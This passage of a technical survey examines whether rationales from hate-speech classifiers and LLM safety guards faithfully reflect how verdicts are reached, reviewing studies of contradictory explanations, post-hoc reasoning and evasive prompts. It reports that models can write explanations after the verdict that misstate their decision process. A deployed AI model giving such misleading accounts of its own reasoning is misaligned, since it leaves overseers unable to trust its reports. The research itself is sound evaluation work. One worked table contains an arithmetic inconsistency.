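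Jain and colleagues call their rationales "faithful by construction", and the final classifier does receive only the rationale. But the words in it depend on another model that processed the whole text and was trained to predict the same label. That model could already have determined the label, as in the earlier example of the film review that mentions Iran. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't readily show why it selected a particular rationale, and that they don't clearly understand how the classifier uses it.

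*PINTO* (2022) applied a similar two-part design to free text. One language model writes a rationale, and a second learns to reason from it, with extra training to make it depend on the rationale more faithfully. The system was more accurate than the alternatives tested, so splitting the work this way doesn't always reduce accuracy.

Larger language models have removed most of the loss for hate speech. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B on PLEAD, either to name the intent directly or to fill slots from which the fixed rule derives the intent. Both models scored above 75% on intent with either method, and slot filling lowered the score by only 2.1 points. The share of trees that matched exactly rose to 25.67% for Gemma and 21.93% for LLaMA.

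The slots probably help here because they are meant to hold all the information needed to apply the policy, whereas a selector can leave out words that matter. Because the loss in accuracy is so small, the quality of the rationales is the larger concern. In a 2024 study, structured rationales made professional moderators faster, but only if they could rely on the rationales.

### Signs that the verdict shapes the slots

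A model may still classify a post as hateful before it selects the slots. In the 2022 error analysis, the system often left out the protected characteristic in posts that it correctly classified as not hateful. For example, it marked "refugees" as the target of a post welcoming more refugees but did not mark them as protected, although the policy lists immigration status as a protected characteristic. A system that applied the policy one slot at a time would mark refugees as protected whether the post was friendly or hostile.

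Another possible cause is that the model learned to copy Calabrese and colleagues' annotators, who marked 836 targets but only 139 protected characteristics in the harmless posts.

The intent penalty may also encourage the model to choose slots that fit a verdict. It improved the F1 score for verdicts by more than five points but barely changed the number of exact trees. A score for choosing the right intent and slots rose from 58.6 to 62.8 on hateful posts and fell from 33.5 to 28.6 on non-hateful ones. This makes sense because only about four sketches are possible for a hateful post, while many lead to "not hateful". The model can satisfy the penalty on a non-hateful post just by leaving any required slot empty.

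The frozen layers stop the model from changing what a sketch means, but the model can still learn to write whichever sketch gives the verdict it predicts.

In the 2025 paper, Calabrese and colleagues tested whether a model recognises a slot regardless of the rest of the post. They trained Gemma on PLEAD to mark only threatening speech. It scored 73.8 on new PLEAD posts but 56.6 on synthetic posts that put familiar threats in unfamiliar contexts. It found "should be shot" in a post abusing lesbians but missed the same words in a post about what "some people believe" about Indigenous Australians. The second post reports a threat, so the model may have left the slot empty because the post as a whole did not seem threatening. One pair of posts can't establish that, but the drop in scores shows that the surrounding text affects whether the model fills the slot.

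To weaken these links, the researchers generated about 364,000 synthetic posts in which each expression appears equally often with every target and every verdict. They then replaced three-quarters of the PLEAD training posts with synthetic ones and tested the models on new combinations of targets and expressions. Gemma's score for slots and words rose from 23 to 45, but its intent score rose only from 46.9 to 50.3. An expert judged about 76% of the test's labels correct, so wrong labels alone do not account for the low intent score.

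Better slot filling also made some verdicts worse. On posts that reject hate speech in unfamiliar words, the retrained models found more of the quoted abuse, and the rule returned "hateful" more often. The exception for counter speech applies only if the model also recognises that the author rejects the abuse. The earlier models may have made this mistake less often because they filled fewer slots.

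### Category scores with a direct route to the verdict

Some guards for chatbots compute their verdict from scores instead of quoted words. *R^2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) starts with models that estimate the probability that a prompt belongs to each of several categories, such as self-harm. It then combines these probabilities using logical rules. One rule might be that self-harm implies "unsafe", and another that instructions for self-harm imply self-harm. Each rule has a weight, so a conclusion that breaks it becomes less likely but isn't ruled out.

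The calculation considers every combination of true and false values for the categories and for "unsafe". For each combination:

F = (product of the probabilities of its values) × exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies)

The final probability of "unsafe" is the total F for combinations in which "unsafe" is true, divided by the total for all combinations. One of the starting probabilities is for "unsafe" itself and comes directly from the prompt. In the researchers' example, this starting probability was 0.48, and the rules raised the final probability to 0.63.

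With invented numbers, suppose that self-harm is the only category and has a score of 0.8, the direct score for "unsafe" is 0.5, and the rule that self-harm implies "unsafe" has weight 2. A combination that satisfies the rule is multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.39:

| Self-harm | Unsafe | F |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.8 × 0.5 × 7.39 = 2.96 |
| true | false | 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.40 |
| false | true | 0.2 × 0.5 × 7.39 = 0.74 |
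| false | false | 0.2 × 0.5 × 7.39 = 0.74 |

The final probability is (2.96 + 0.74) / 4.84, or about 0.76. If the direct score were 0.1 instead, the probability would be about 0.26. With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict would change from "unsafe" to "safe", even though the self-harm score and the rule stayed the same.

Because the direct score can bypass the categories and rules and decide the verdict, a rationale that listed only those would be incomplete. Adding the direct score would complete the account of the last step, but a number alone gives a moderator no reason they can check against the prompt. The category scores have the same limitation, since they come from trained models that don't show what in the prompt led to them.

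The design does have practical advantages. Kang and Li report that it outperformed LlamaGuard, a guard model from Meta, by 30.2% on a set of chatbot conversations and by 59.5% against attempts to evade detection. The design also lets developers add a category by editing the rules.

*Explain the Flag* (2026) combines two kinds of evidence for hate speech in English, French and Greek. One part of the system finds derogatory terms from curated vocabularies and determines their meaning in context, while a language model judges whether the text attacks a group. The system merges their outputs into a written explanation. Readers can check a vocabulary match, but the language model's reason for its judgement, like any other stated reason, may be a justification produced afterwards. Human evaluators rated the explanations highly, which is evidence that they are plausible.

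### Two orders trained on one dataset

*REMEDy* (Piano, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) trained both joint models and pipelines on the same data. The dataset contains 6,011 chatbot prompts, with passages marked in the unsafe and ambiguous ones. In a request for instructions to make a deadly poison, "create a deadly poison" is labelled a crime act and "deadly poison" a harmful instrument. In a question about the best hacker movies, "best hacker movies" is labelled "harmless" to teach models that "hacker" is not a threat in that context.

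The researchers trained four language models to return an overall label (malicious, doubtful or benign) and a list of marked passages. They describe this as a joint task, and no rule makes the label depend on the passages. Their instructions and examples both put the label first, so if a model follows this order, its verdict is fixed before it writes any of the rationale.

They also trained two smaller models, GLiNER and NuNER, that only mark passages. A fixed rule then determines the verdict. A prompt is safe if the model marks nothing or only harmless passages, and unsafe otherwise. In these pipelines, as in PLEAD, the verdict depends on the labels of the passages and not on their exact words.

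The pipelines did nearly as well on familiar kinds of prompts but much worse on new ones, especially those written to evade detection:

| F1 score | Gemma2-9B (joint) | GLiNER (pipeline) | NuNER (pipeline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REMEDy test prompts | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| New dataset, all prompts | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| New dataset, evasive prompts | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The joint models are also much larger, so these gaps don't show how much the fixed rule alone lowers performance. A fairer comparison would apply the rule to the passages Gemma marks and measure how often the result differs from Gemma's own label.

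Training on passages changed the joint models' verdicts. Piano and colleagues trained some versions on labels alone and compared them with the joint models on harmless prompts that look dangerous. Gemma's accuracy was 68% with labels alone and 82% with all the marked passages, but only 64% when the researchers left out the harmless passages. Learning to mark harmless passages evidently helped the model avoid false alarms. But this effect of training doesn't show that the passages Gemma marks in a new prompt influence its label for that prompt.

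The researchers also asked seven people to rate the "faithfulness" of Gemma's passages on 100 malicious prompts, and the average was 2.89 out of 3. The raters judged whether the passages justified the label, so the score measures plausibility, as do the ratings in *Disagreeing Rationales*.

Unlike the joint models, GLiNER and NuNER can never call a prompt safe after marking a crime act in it.

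## Contradictions in models that predict verdict and rationale together

The joint models that Piano and colleagues trained have no such rule, so they can mark a crime act in a prompt and still label the prompt benign. Researchers have measured how often models contradict themselves in this way, first on reading tests and later in guards for chatbots. Some looked for verdicts that don't follow from the rationale in the same output. Others compared a model's rationales for two inputs and looked for pairs that can't both be true, even if each verdict fits its own rationale.

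### Contradictory reasons for similar inputs

An early and much-cited warning came from Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!* Their model read a premise and a hypothesis and decided whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, conflicts with it or does neither. It had learned from about 570,000 such pairs, each with a human explanation of the correct label. To find contradictions, the researchers attacked it in three steps:

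1. They took one of the model's rationales and built statements that contradict it, by deleting "not" or by moving its words into a sentence pattern typical of another label.
2. A second network, trained to run the model's explanation step backwards, turned each contradictory statement into a new hypothesis about the same premise.
3. They gave the new hypothesis to the model and checked whether it wrote exactly the contradictory statement.

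One premise described a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted that the hypothesis follows from the premise and gave the rationale "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it predicted that the hypothesis contradicts the premise and gave the rationale "Snowboarding is not done outside."

From 9,824 test pairs, the attack found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory reasons. The researchers estimated that about 443 of them came from realistic hypotheses, a success rate of 4.51%. They also searched for contradictions by hand three times and found none, so a human spot check could easily miss the problem.

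This result is weak evidence against joint prediction, because the model was a pipeline in which one network wrote the explanation and a separate network then predicted the label from the explanation alone. The second network was 96.83% accurate on its own test, so a label usually did follow from its explanation, and a contradiction between two explanations usually carried over to the labels. A pipeline keeps each verdict consistent with its own rationale without making the rationales for different inputs consistent with each other.

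Contradictory reasons may also both be faithful. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers two questions about the same picture of a dog. If the model recognises the dog when processing one question but not the other, the reasons "there is a dog" and "there is no dog" both reflect what led to its answers. A contradiction shows that the model either decided badly or reported its decision badly, but it doesn't show which of the two happened.

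*KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) later tested a joint model, WT5-base, which produces a label and an explanation together. It replaced the earlier attack's handwritten sentence patterns with general rules, such as adding "not" or swapping an adjective for its opposite, and took the opposites from a database of everyday knowledge. The old attack succeeded on 2.19% of the premise-hypothesis pairs and took ten days, while the new one succeeded on 12.88% in 40 minutes. Such rates are therefore minimum figures that depend on how good the attack is.

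Jang and colleagues also attacked two models that write explanations before a separate part chooses the answer:

| Task | Model | Design | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | NILE | one explanation per label, then a choice | 3.13% |
| Premise and hypothesis | WT5-base | joint | 12.88% |
| Common-sense questions | CAGE | explanation, then answer | 0.42% |
| Common-sense questions | WT5-base | joint | 0.95% |

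The joint model produced more contradictions on both tasks, as critics of joint prediction would expect. But the models differ in more than the order of their steps, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of joint prediction. On the common-sense questions, human raters found WT5-base's explanations more plausible than CAGE's (0.55 against 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1), although WT5-base contradicted itself more often.

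To reduce contradictions, Jang and colleagues added relevant facts from a knowledge database to each input. This lowered WT5-base's rate on the premise-hypothesis pairs only slightly, from 12.88% to 11.45%.

### Explaining before or after the answer

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, looked for contradictions within one output. They showed language models a few worked examples, then asked for an answer and an explanation, in either order. One of their tests used short artificial texts with statements such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", followed by a question such as "Who hangs out with a student?" The correct explanation consists of the two relevant statements, so a program could check whether an explanation was true to the text and whether it entailed the model's answer.

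All four models are now obsolete, but they show a clear pattern:

| Model | Order | Correct answer | True explanation | Explanation entails answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | explanation first | 30.0% | 77.2% | 47.2% |
| OPT | answer first | 39.6% | 64.0% | 81.2% |
| GPT-3 | explanation first | 46.8% | 59.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-3 | answer first | 52.4% | 52.4% | 83.2% |
| InstructGPT | explanation first | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
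| InstructGPT | answer first | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | explanation first | 86.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | answer first | 81.6% | 83.2% | 96.4% |

Every model contradicted itself more often when it explained before answering. InstructGPT's explanation failed to entail its answer 35.2% of the time in that order, compared with 4.8% when the answer came first. A model that explains first can still answer without using its explanation, while one that has already answered can write an explanation to match.

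The pattern did not hold for harder questions about several paragraphs of text, where Ye and Durrett judged the explanations themselves. When InstructGPT explained first, its explanations were true 79.6% of the time and entailed the answer 91.2% of the time, compared with 69.2% and 82.0% when it answered first.

An explanation that comes after the answer can still help someone check it, because if the explanation is true and entails the answer, the answer must be correct. For InstructGPT on the artificial texts, the truth of the explanation matched the correctness of the answer 89.6% of the time when the answer came first, but only 66.5% when the explanation came first. Ye and Durrett went through the model's five most likely answers and chose the first with a true explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

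Similarly, a moderator who sees that the reason given for flagging "Artists are parasites" is false has grounds to doubt the verdict. A vaguer reason, such as "This post is offensive", would be true but wouldn't establish a violation, so the check would fail.

Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. On premise-hypothesis pairs, InstructGPT was 56.8% accurate without explanations, 41.8% when it explained first and 59.4% when it answered first. Even when it answered first, the explanations in the worked examples could influence the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the explanation, and that asking for both can interfere with the decision. A platform that turns on rationales only for an audit may therefore audit different verdicts from those its classifier normally returns.

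Later work covers far more capable models but mostly measures faithfulness, not contradictions. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested 75 models and found that larger and more capable ones gave more faithful explanations. They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Causal faithfulness means the answer depends on the written reasoning, which is possible only if the reasoning comes first. Explanatory faithfulness means the text accurately describes how the model decided, which an explanation written afterwards could also do.

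*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found evidence that models' explanations help explain their decisions. Other models predicted a model's behaviour more accurately after reading its explanations, and for the best models the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Beyond a modest level of ability, however, larger models showed no clear improvement.

Results are less encouraging when researchers ask a model how an input would have to change for its answer to change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models proposed either changes too large to reveal much or small changes that misrepresented their behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models did better, but that a prompt built around rationales made the proposed changes more human-like but less faithful.

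### Tests for a link between label and rationale

The best early evidence for joint models comes from Wiegreffe and colleagues. They used a 220-million-parameter version of the language model T5 that returned an answer and a rationale together. It outperformed a pipeline of two such models, which had twice as many parameters. The researchers then devised two tests of whether the joint model's answers and rationales depended on the same internal processing.

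The noise test adds random numbers to the model's internal representation of the input words. If answer and rationale are linked, they should break down at about the same level of noise. Wiegreffe and colleagues counted how many answers changed, and measured the quality of a rationale by how much it helped another model choose the correct answer:

quality = accuracy with input and rationale − accuracy with input alone

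On common-sense questions with three possible answers, the model's answers and rationales were both stable up to a noise variance of 15 and had broken down by 20. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model still answered "have fun" at 15 and gave a fitting reason. At 20, it returned no valid answer, and its rationale was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

This result rules out a model whose rationale stays the same when its answer changes, such as one that attaches a stock sentence to every verdict. But a model can pass even if the only link between its verdict and rationale is a shared reading of the input. If noise makes the input unreadable, two output layers will both fail even if they never exchange information.

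The word-importance test measures whether the same words matter to both the answer and the rationale. The researchers ranked the words by their importance for each output separately, using gradients, which measure how strongly a tiny change in a word's representation would affect that output. They then hid the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words in each ranking and retrained the model. In both directions, hiding the words that mattered to one output damaged the other more than hiding random words did.

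Overlap of this kind is a weak test. If one person labeled "Immigrants are parasites" and another explained the correct label, both would need the words "immigrants" and "parasites". They would pass the test even if they worked separately and neither knew how the other had reached a conclusion.

The model also writes its answer before its rationale, so any link between them could come entirely from the answer influencing the rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues present the tests only as a sanity check, and quote a warning from the developers of this type of model that it could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

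### Guards that reason one way and decide the other

Reasoning guards write their rationale first, but their verdicts can contradict it too. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of failure. In under-enforcement, the guard's reasoning identifies harm but its verdict is "safe". In over-enforcement, the reasoning concludes that the content is acceptable but the verdict is "unsafe". In both cases, the verdict must depend on something other than the conclusion of the written reasoning.

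To measure the problem, the researchers had a model act as judge and give each output two scores. Policy grounding, G, measures whether the reasoning applies the safety policy correctly to the content. Decision entailment, E, measures whether the verdict follows from the reasoning. A weight λ combines them:

consistency = λG + (1 − λ)E

The entailment scale runs from 1 to 10, with 10 for reasoning that fully supports the verdict and 1 to 3 for reasoning that reaches the opposite conclusion. The combined score can hide such a contradiction. With equal weights, a guard that scores 10 for applying the policy but 2 for entailment would get a 6, the same as a guard that scores 6 on both. Wang and colleagues therefore identify contradictions by a low entailment score alone.

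Verdicts were less accurate on inputs with lower consistency scores. Part of this link comes from the scoring itself, because the judge is instructed to deduct points from the entailment score when reasoning overlooks the context and leads to a misjudgement.

#### Training on reasons that fit the verdict

Most moderation datasets contain verdicts but no rationales, so Wang and colleagues had a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, write them. They gave it the policy, the content and the correct verdict for each example. They kept only the rationales with high consistency scores, then trained a smaller guard model to write the rationale before the verdict.

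The training rationales therefore justify a verdict that the teacher already had. Training a guard to imitate them encourages the process that Na describes, in which a guard reaches an implicit verdict and then generates an argument for it. Na's tests of one reasoning guard suggest that its verdict is fixed before the chain of thought begins. Filtering doesn't help, because a rationale written to fit a verdict will usually entail it.

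Wang and colleagues recognise that a guard could learn to write plausible reasoning while still deciding in some other way. Their second training method, which they call functional coupling alignment, tries to prevent this inside the network. It works on attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another:

1. The researchers trace which heads matter most for writing the rationale and which matter most for the verdict.
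2. They add up the average activity of each group to get two vectors, one for reasoning and one for deciding.
3. They calculate the same vectors from examples with high consistency scores and use them as fixed targets.
4. They train the guard to bring its own vectors closer to the targets.

Let d₁ be the difference between the guard's reasoning vector and its target, and d₂ the same difference for the deciding vector. The penalty is:

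L = |d₁|² + |d₂|² + η|d₂ − d₁|²

The last term, with weight η, is smallest when both vectors differ from their targets in the same direction and by the same amount, so it preserves the relation between them. Another penalty keeps the guard's outputs close to those it produced before this stage.

The method makes the guard's average internal activity resemble its activity in consistent examples, but it doesn't force the verdict to depend on the written reasoning. If the guard also reached its verdict before writing the reasoning in those examples, matching them would preserve that order.

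#### What each part contributed

Ordinary training on unfiltered rationales left both under-enforcement and over-enforcement. Filtering the rationales reduced them, and alignment reduced them further. Wang and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. These are the results for the larger guard, with 7 billion parameters, on harmful prompts:

| Version | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
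| Untrained base model | 69.94 | 8.02 |
| Without the filtered rationales | 75.90 | 9.13 |
| Without alignment | 81.10 | 9.11 |
| Full method | 81.58 | 9.39 |

The filtered rationales account for most of the gain in accuracy. Removing them lowered F1 by 5.7 points but consistency by only 0.26, so a much less accurate guard can give verdicts that are almost as consistent with its rationales. Alignment raised F1 by about half a point and consistency by 0.28 points.

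Such small differences in consistency call for caution, because in another comparison the same base model has the same F1 score but a consistency score of 8.39, a change of 0.37 that is larger than the gain from alignment. The researchers did find that aligning these heads worked better than aligning randomly chosen ones.

They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer better outputs over worse ones. It scored higher on consistency than their own method (9.65 against 9.36) but lower on F1 (80.69 against 81.58). A developer choosing between the two by consistency score alone would have picked the less accurate guard.

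Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased and that its scores need more human validation. Even a perfect judge could detect only contradictions between a guard's reasoning and its verdict. It could not detect whether the guard had produced the verdict first and then generated reasoning to match.

### Rationales produced after the verdict

Some guards don't have the problem of enforcing their own reasoning, because they return the verdict before writing any. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard for text, images, video and audio that returns a label, then the violated categories, then a critique explaining the decision. The paper describes the critique as an "intermediate representation" of the decision process, but the critique can't be an intermediate step towards the label, because the model writes the label first.

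The critiques do affect the guard during training. Zhu and colleagues trained one version on labels alone and another on labels, categories and critiques, again written by larger models that had received the correct labels. Average F1 scores were higher with critiques in every medium:

| Training | Text | Image | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 75.7 | 74.0 | 79.8 | 63.7 |
| With critiques | 77.2 | 75.2 | 81.4 | 65.8 |

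On two tests that combined text with video or audio, Zhu and colleagues' guard was less accurate than the original model when trained on labels alone, and more accurate when trained with critiques. Learning to write critiques apparently taught the guard something useful about unsafe content. But these results don't show that its critique of a new post describes how it chose the label.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) makes the written reasoning optional. A teacher model writes the best case for calling a prompt safe, then the best case for calling it unsafe, and then a comparison of the two. The paper's guard, LR-Guard, replaces this text with 32 learned input tokens that have no meaning as words. Eight are for the safe case, eight for the unsafe case and 16 for the comparison. The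 guard processes them all in one pass and returns a verdict with a list of unsafe phrases.

If someone asks for the reasoning, a separate add-on to the same language model reconstructs it from LR-Guard's stored internal states. The main benefit is speed. Handling one prompt at a time, LR-Guard took about 0.5 seconds to give a verdict, or 2.8 seconds with the reconstructed reasoning, while the teacher model took 9.8 seconds.

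The reconstruction never affects the verdict. The add-on has no access to the verdict either, because it works from states stored before the guard writes the verdict. LR-Guard is therefore close to the simplest form of joint prediction, and its reconstruction sometimes contradicts its verdict. One annotator examined 100 prompts, half of them safe, and found that the conclusion of the reconstructed comparison agreed with the verdict in 85. The other 15 texts would not have given an auditor a usable reason for the verdict.

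Differences in training may explain some of these cases. The guard learned to return correct labels, while the add-on learned to reproduce the teacher's text, and the teacher was sometimes wrong. The annotator also found that all three parts of the reconstruction kept the teacher's meaning for 72 of the 100 prompts. But this measures how well LR-Guard imitates its teacher's reasoning, and LR-Guard doesn't reach its verdicts by writing that reasoning.

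Islam and colleagues tested whether the learned tokens influence the verdict. They replaced the internal states at those 32 positions with states from another prompt of similar length that the guard had classified correctly. The guard's confidence in the correct label rose on average when both prompts had the same correct label, and generally fell when the other prompt had the opposite one.

The states therefore help to produce the verdict, which gives LR-Guard's reconstructions a better basis than those of a generator that is given only the post and the verdict. However, the swap would have the same effect if the 32 positions held little more than a signal for "safe" or "unsafe". The add-on also has access to the original prompt, so it could produce a good argument without recovering one from those states. A better test would swap the states of two unsafe prompts, such as a request for a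 poison and a request for a stolen password, while still giving the add-on the original prompt in each case. If the reconstructed reasoning for the poison request then discussed passwords, its content would at least come from the states that Islam and colleagues showed to affect the verdict.

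## Tests that change the post or the policy

Swapping LR-Guard's internal states required access to the model's internals, but other tests require only the ability to rerun the classifier. A researcher can change the post and check whether the verdict changes as the rationale would suggest. If the rationale names a rule, the researcher can instead test it by keeping the post the same and changing the policy.

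### Removing the cited words

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two deletion measures introduced earlier, became standard after DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) used them in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Suppose that a classifier flags the post "I said it before the election and I still say it: immigrants are parasites", and cites the last three words. Its hateful score is 0.92 for the full post, 0.35 without the cited words and 0.88 for those words alone:

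- comprehensiveness = 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57
- sufficiency = 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04

The first drop is large and the second is small, so this rationale does well on both measures.

Still, a drop of 0.57 needs to be compared with the drop from removing random words. If removing three random words lowers the score by 0.20 on average, only 0.37 of the drop comes from the choice of words. The rationale's length also affects the results, since one that cites the whole post has a sufficiency of exactly zero and leaves nothing behind when removed, but gives a moderator no information.

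A faithful rationale can also have low comprehensiveness. If the post contained a second insult, removing the first might leave the score at 0.90. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.02, even if the classifier had responded to both insults.

### Training classifiers to highlight what people highlight

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2021) applied these measures to moderation with *HateXplain*, a dataset of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and marked the words that justified their label. The researchers also trained classifiers to give the marked words higher attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the network's internal representation of the post.

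This training made an older kind of network highlight more of the words that people had marked, but its comprehensiveness stayed at about 0.28. For BERT, the training did not even increase the overlap with the words people had marked.

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, got much closer to the human highlights. They chose one attention head in BERT and penalised it during training for differing from the words that at least half of the annotators had marked. The overlap score in the table counts a highlight as a match only if it overlaps the human one by more than half:

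| Classifier | Overlap with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: BERT | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| English: BERT with the 2021 training | 0.120 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| English: Eilertsen and colleagues | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 |
| Portuguese: BERTimbau with LIME | 0.586 | 0.909 | 0.024 |
| Portuguese: Eilertsen and colleagues | 0.716 | 0.454 | −0.036 |

In English, the overlap quadrupled while comprehensiveness fell slightly and sufficiency improved. Sufficiency's negative value means that the classifier was more confident when it saw only the highlighted words than the whole post. In Portuguese, the new method's comprehensiveness was half that of LIME, which scores words by hiding some of them and recording how the prediction changes. LIME has an advantage on this measure because it selects words in nearly the same way the measure tests them.

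Plausibility rose sharply, but the evidence on faithfulness is mixed. One reason may be that the penalty applied to only one of the 144 attention heads in this version of BERT, so the rest of the network could still classify posts much as before.

Two of Eilertsen and colleagues' examples suggest that this can happen. One post compares admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. The trained head focused on the words that people had marked as their reasons for choosing "hate speech", but the classifier still returned "offensive", as it had without the training. In a friendly post containing a reclaimed racial slur, the head put about 99% of its weight on the slur, and the classifier correctly returned "normal". A moderator who saw only the highlight would probably have guessed that the classifier had flagged the post.

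In one comparison, *Disagreeing Rationales* retrains an earlier system that learns to fill in hidden parts of the human highlighting before it learns the labels. When graded decisions, which preserve disagreement among annotators, replaced majority decisions, the overlap score rose from 0.141 to 0.498, but faithfulness got worse. Comprehensiveness fell from 0.479 to 0.370, and sufficiency worsened from 0.067 to 0.095.

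Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, concluded that training on human highlights improved both plausibility and faithfulness. However, they gave no highlight scores for the same classifiers without this training, so their results can't show an improvement in either. The results do show that one classifier can score higher than another on plausibility but lower on faithfulness. On posts mixing Hindi and English, the classifier trained with LIME had the highest overlap with people's highlights (0.27), and removing the words it highlighted lowered its confidence by 0.41. A classifier trained with a gradient-based method had an overlap of only 0.07, but its confidence dropped by 0.68.

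In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers for Hindi, Telugu and English, first on human highlights and then on the classifiers' own word scores. The final rationale combines the classifier's top words with words chosen by a separate language model, LLaMA-3.1. LLaMA-3.1 plays no part in the classifier's decision, so any word that only it selects is a justification added from outside the classifier.

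The formula for the word scores also has a problem. As printed, it scores the words in a short phrase by the difference between the classifier's output for the whole post and its output for the phrase alone. If the whole post scores 0.92, "parasites" alone 0.85 and "are" alone 0.05, then "parasites" gets an importance score of 0.07 and "are" gets 0.87. The method would make sense if the second output were for the post without the phrase.

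### Scoring a written rationale

Hu and Lee's HateXScore applies the deletion test to free text. It finds the words that a written rationale quotes from the post, masks them and measures how far the classifier's hateful probability moves. Let d be the size of that change. The score is the average of four parts:

| Part | Hateful verdict | Non-hateful verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | 1 if the rationale states one | 1 if the rationale states one |
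| Quotation | d | 1 − d |
| Group | 1 if it names a protected group | 1 if it names a protected group |
| Consistency | 1 if quotation is at least 0.3 and group is 1 | 1 if quotation is below 0.3 and group is 0 |

The quotation part is zero if the rationale quotes nothing or the whole post. If the verdict is "hateful", a further check tests whether the rationale connects the group to the hateful content.

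The formulas work as intended for hateful verdicts. If the rationale for the earlier post states a conclusion, quotes "immigrants are parasites" and names immigrants as the target, its score is (1 + 0.57 + 1 + 1) / 4, or about 0.89.

The parts of the score conflict for non-hateful verdicts. Masking harmless quoted words should hardly change the probability, so the quotation score is close to 1. But the consistency part requires a quotation score below 0.3, which means that masking the words must change the probability by more than 0.7. The group part also rewards naming a protected group, while the consistency part requires that none be named. A non-hateful verdict can therefore score at most 0.75, compared with 1 for a hateful one.

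Suppose a classifier correctly passes the post "Artists are parasites", giving it a 0.20 probability of being hateful, and that this probability falls to 0.05 when "parasites" is masked. Its rationale quotes that word and explains that the policy does not protect professions. This rationale scores (1 + 0.85 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.46. A rationale that says only that the post is not hateful scores (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4, or 0.50.

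Hu and Lee write that a non-hateful verdict should generally lack strong causal evidence. They may have meant the consistency rule to require a small d, not a small quotation score. That reading would resolve the first conflict but not the second.

It also would not explain their results for GPT-4o on KOLD, a Korean dataset in which half of the posts are hateful. Hu and Lee report that 99.7% of the rationales named a protected group and 98.0% were consistent. Under the printed rule, a non-hateful verdict can be consistent only if its rationale names no group, and only 0.3% of the rationales named none. At least 97.7% of the verdicts must therefore have been "hateful", so the accuracy could not exceed about 52%. They report 74.1%, so the formulas they printed can't be exactly the ones they used for these results.

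The overall scores therefore need caution, and all seven models that Hu and Lee tested are now old, but some differences between models are large. On HateCheck, LLaMA-8B was 92.7% accurate and scored 0.751 for quotation, while Mistral-7B was 85.3% accurate but scored only 0.156. More than two-thirds of HateCheck's posts are hateful, so the low figure suggests that the words Mistral quoted often made little difference to its verdict. Larger models did not reliably score higher for quotation. Across three sizes of Gemma, accuracy on HateXplain rose from 31.0% to 55.5% to 57.1%, while the quotation score rose from 0.294 to 0.447, then fell to 0.365.

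Hu and Lee also looked at cases where a model's verdict differed from the dataset's label. Annotators sided with the model 74.8% of the time when its rationale scored above 0.5, and with the label 77.3% of the time otherwise. High scores may help find mistakes in the labels. But the annotators had read the rationales before deciding, so a good argument may have persuaded them.

Even where the quotation part works, it tests the quoted words, not how the rationale was produced. Hu and Lee unintentionally showed this when they edited one rationale by hand to remove the name of the targeted group and its quotation score stayed at 1. A separate text generator that is good at guessing which words matter would score just as well.

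### Deleting a guard's evidence phrases

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), who built LR-Guard, also used deletion to test a related guard, ARBITER, in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. They trained ARBITER to argue both sides and compare them, as LR-Guard's teacher model does, and then to give a label and list the unsafe phrases in the prompt. For the test, they deleted the first listed phrase, the first two, the first three or all of them, and ran the guard again each time.

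The average probability of "unsafe" started at 0.99. These are the averages after deletion for guards tested on the same kind of prompts as in their training:

| Dataset | One phrase deleted | Two | Three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 0.542 | 0.289 | 0.217 | 0.192 |
| ToxicChat | 0.642 | 0.520 | 0.471 | 0.428 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.877 | 0.753 | 0.627 | 0.561 |

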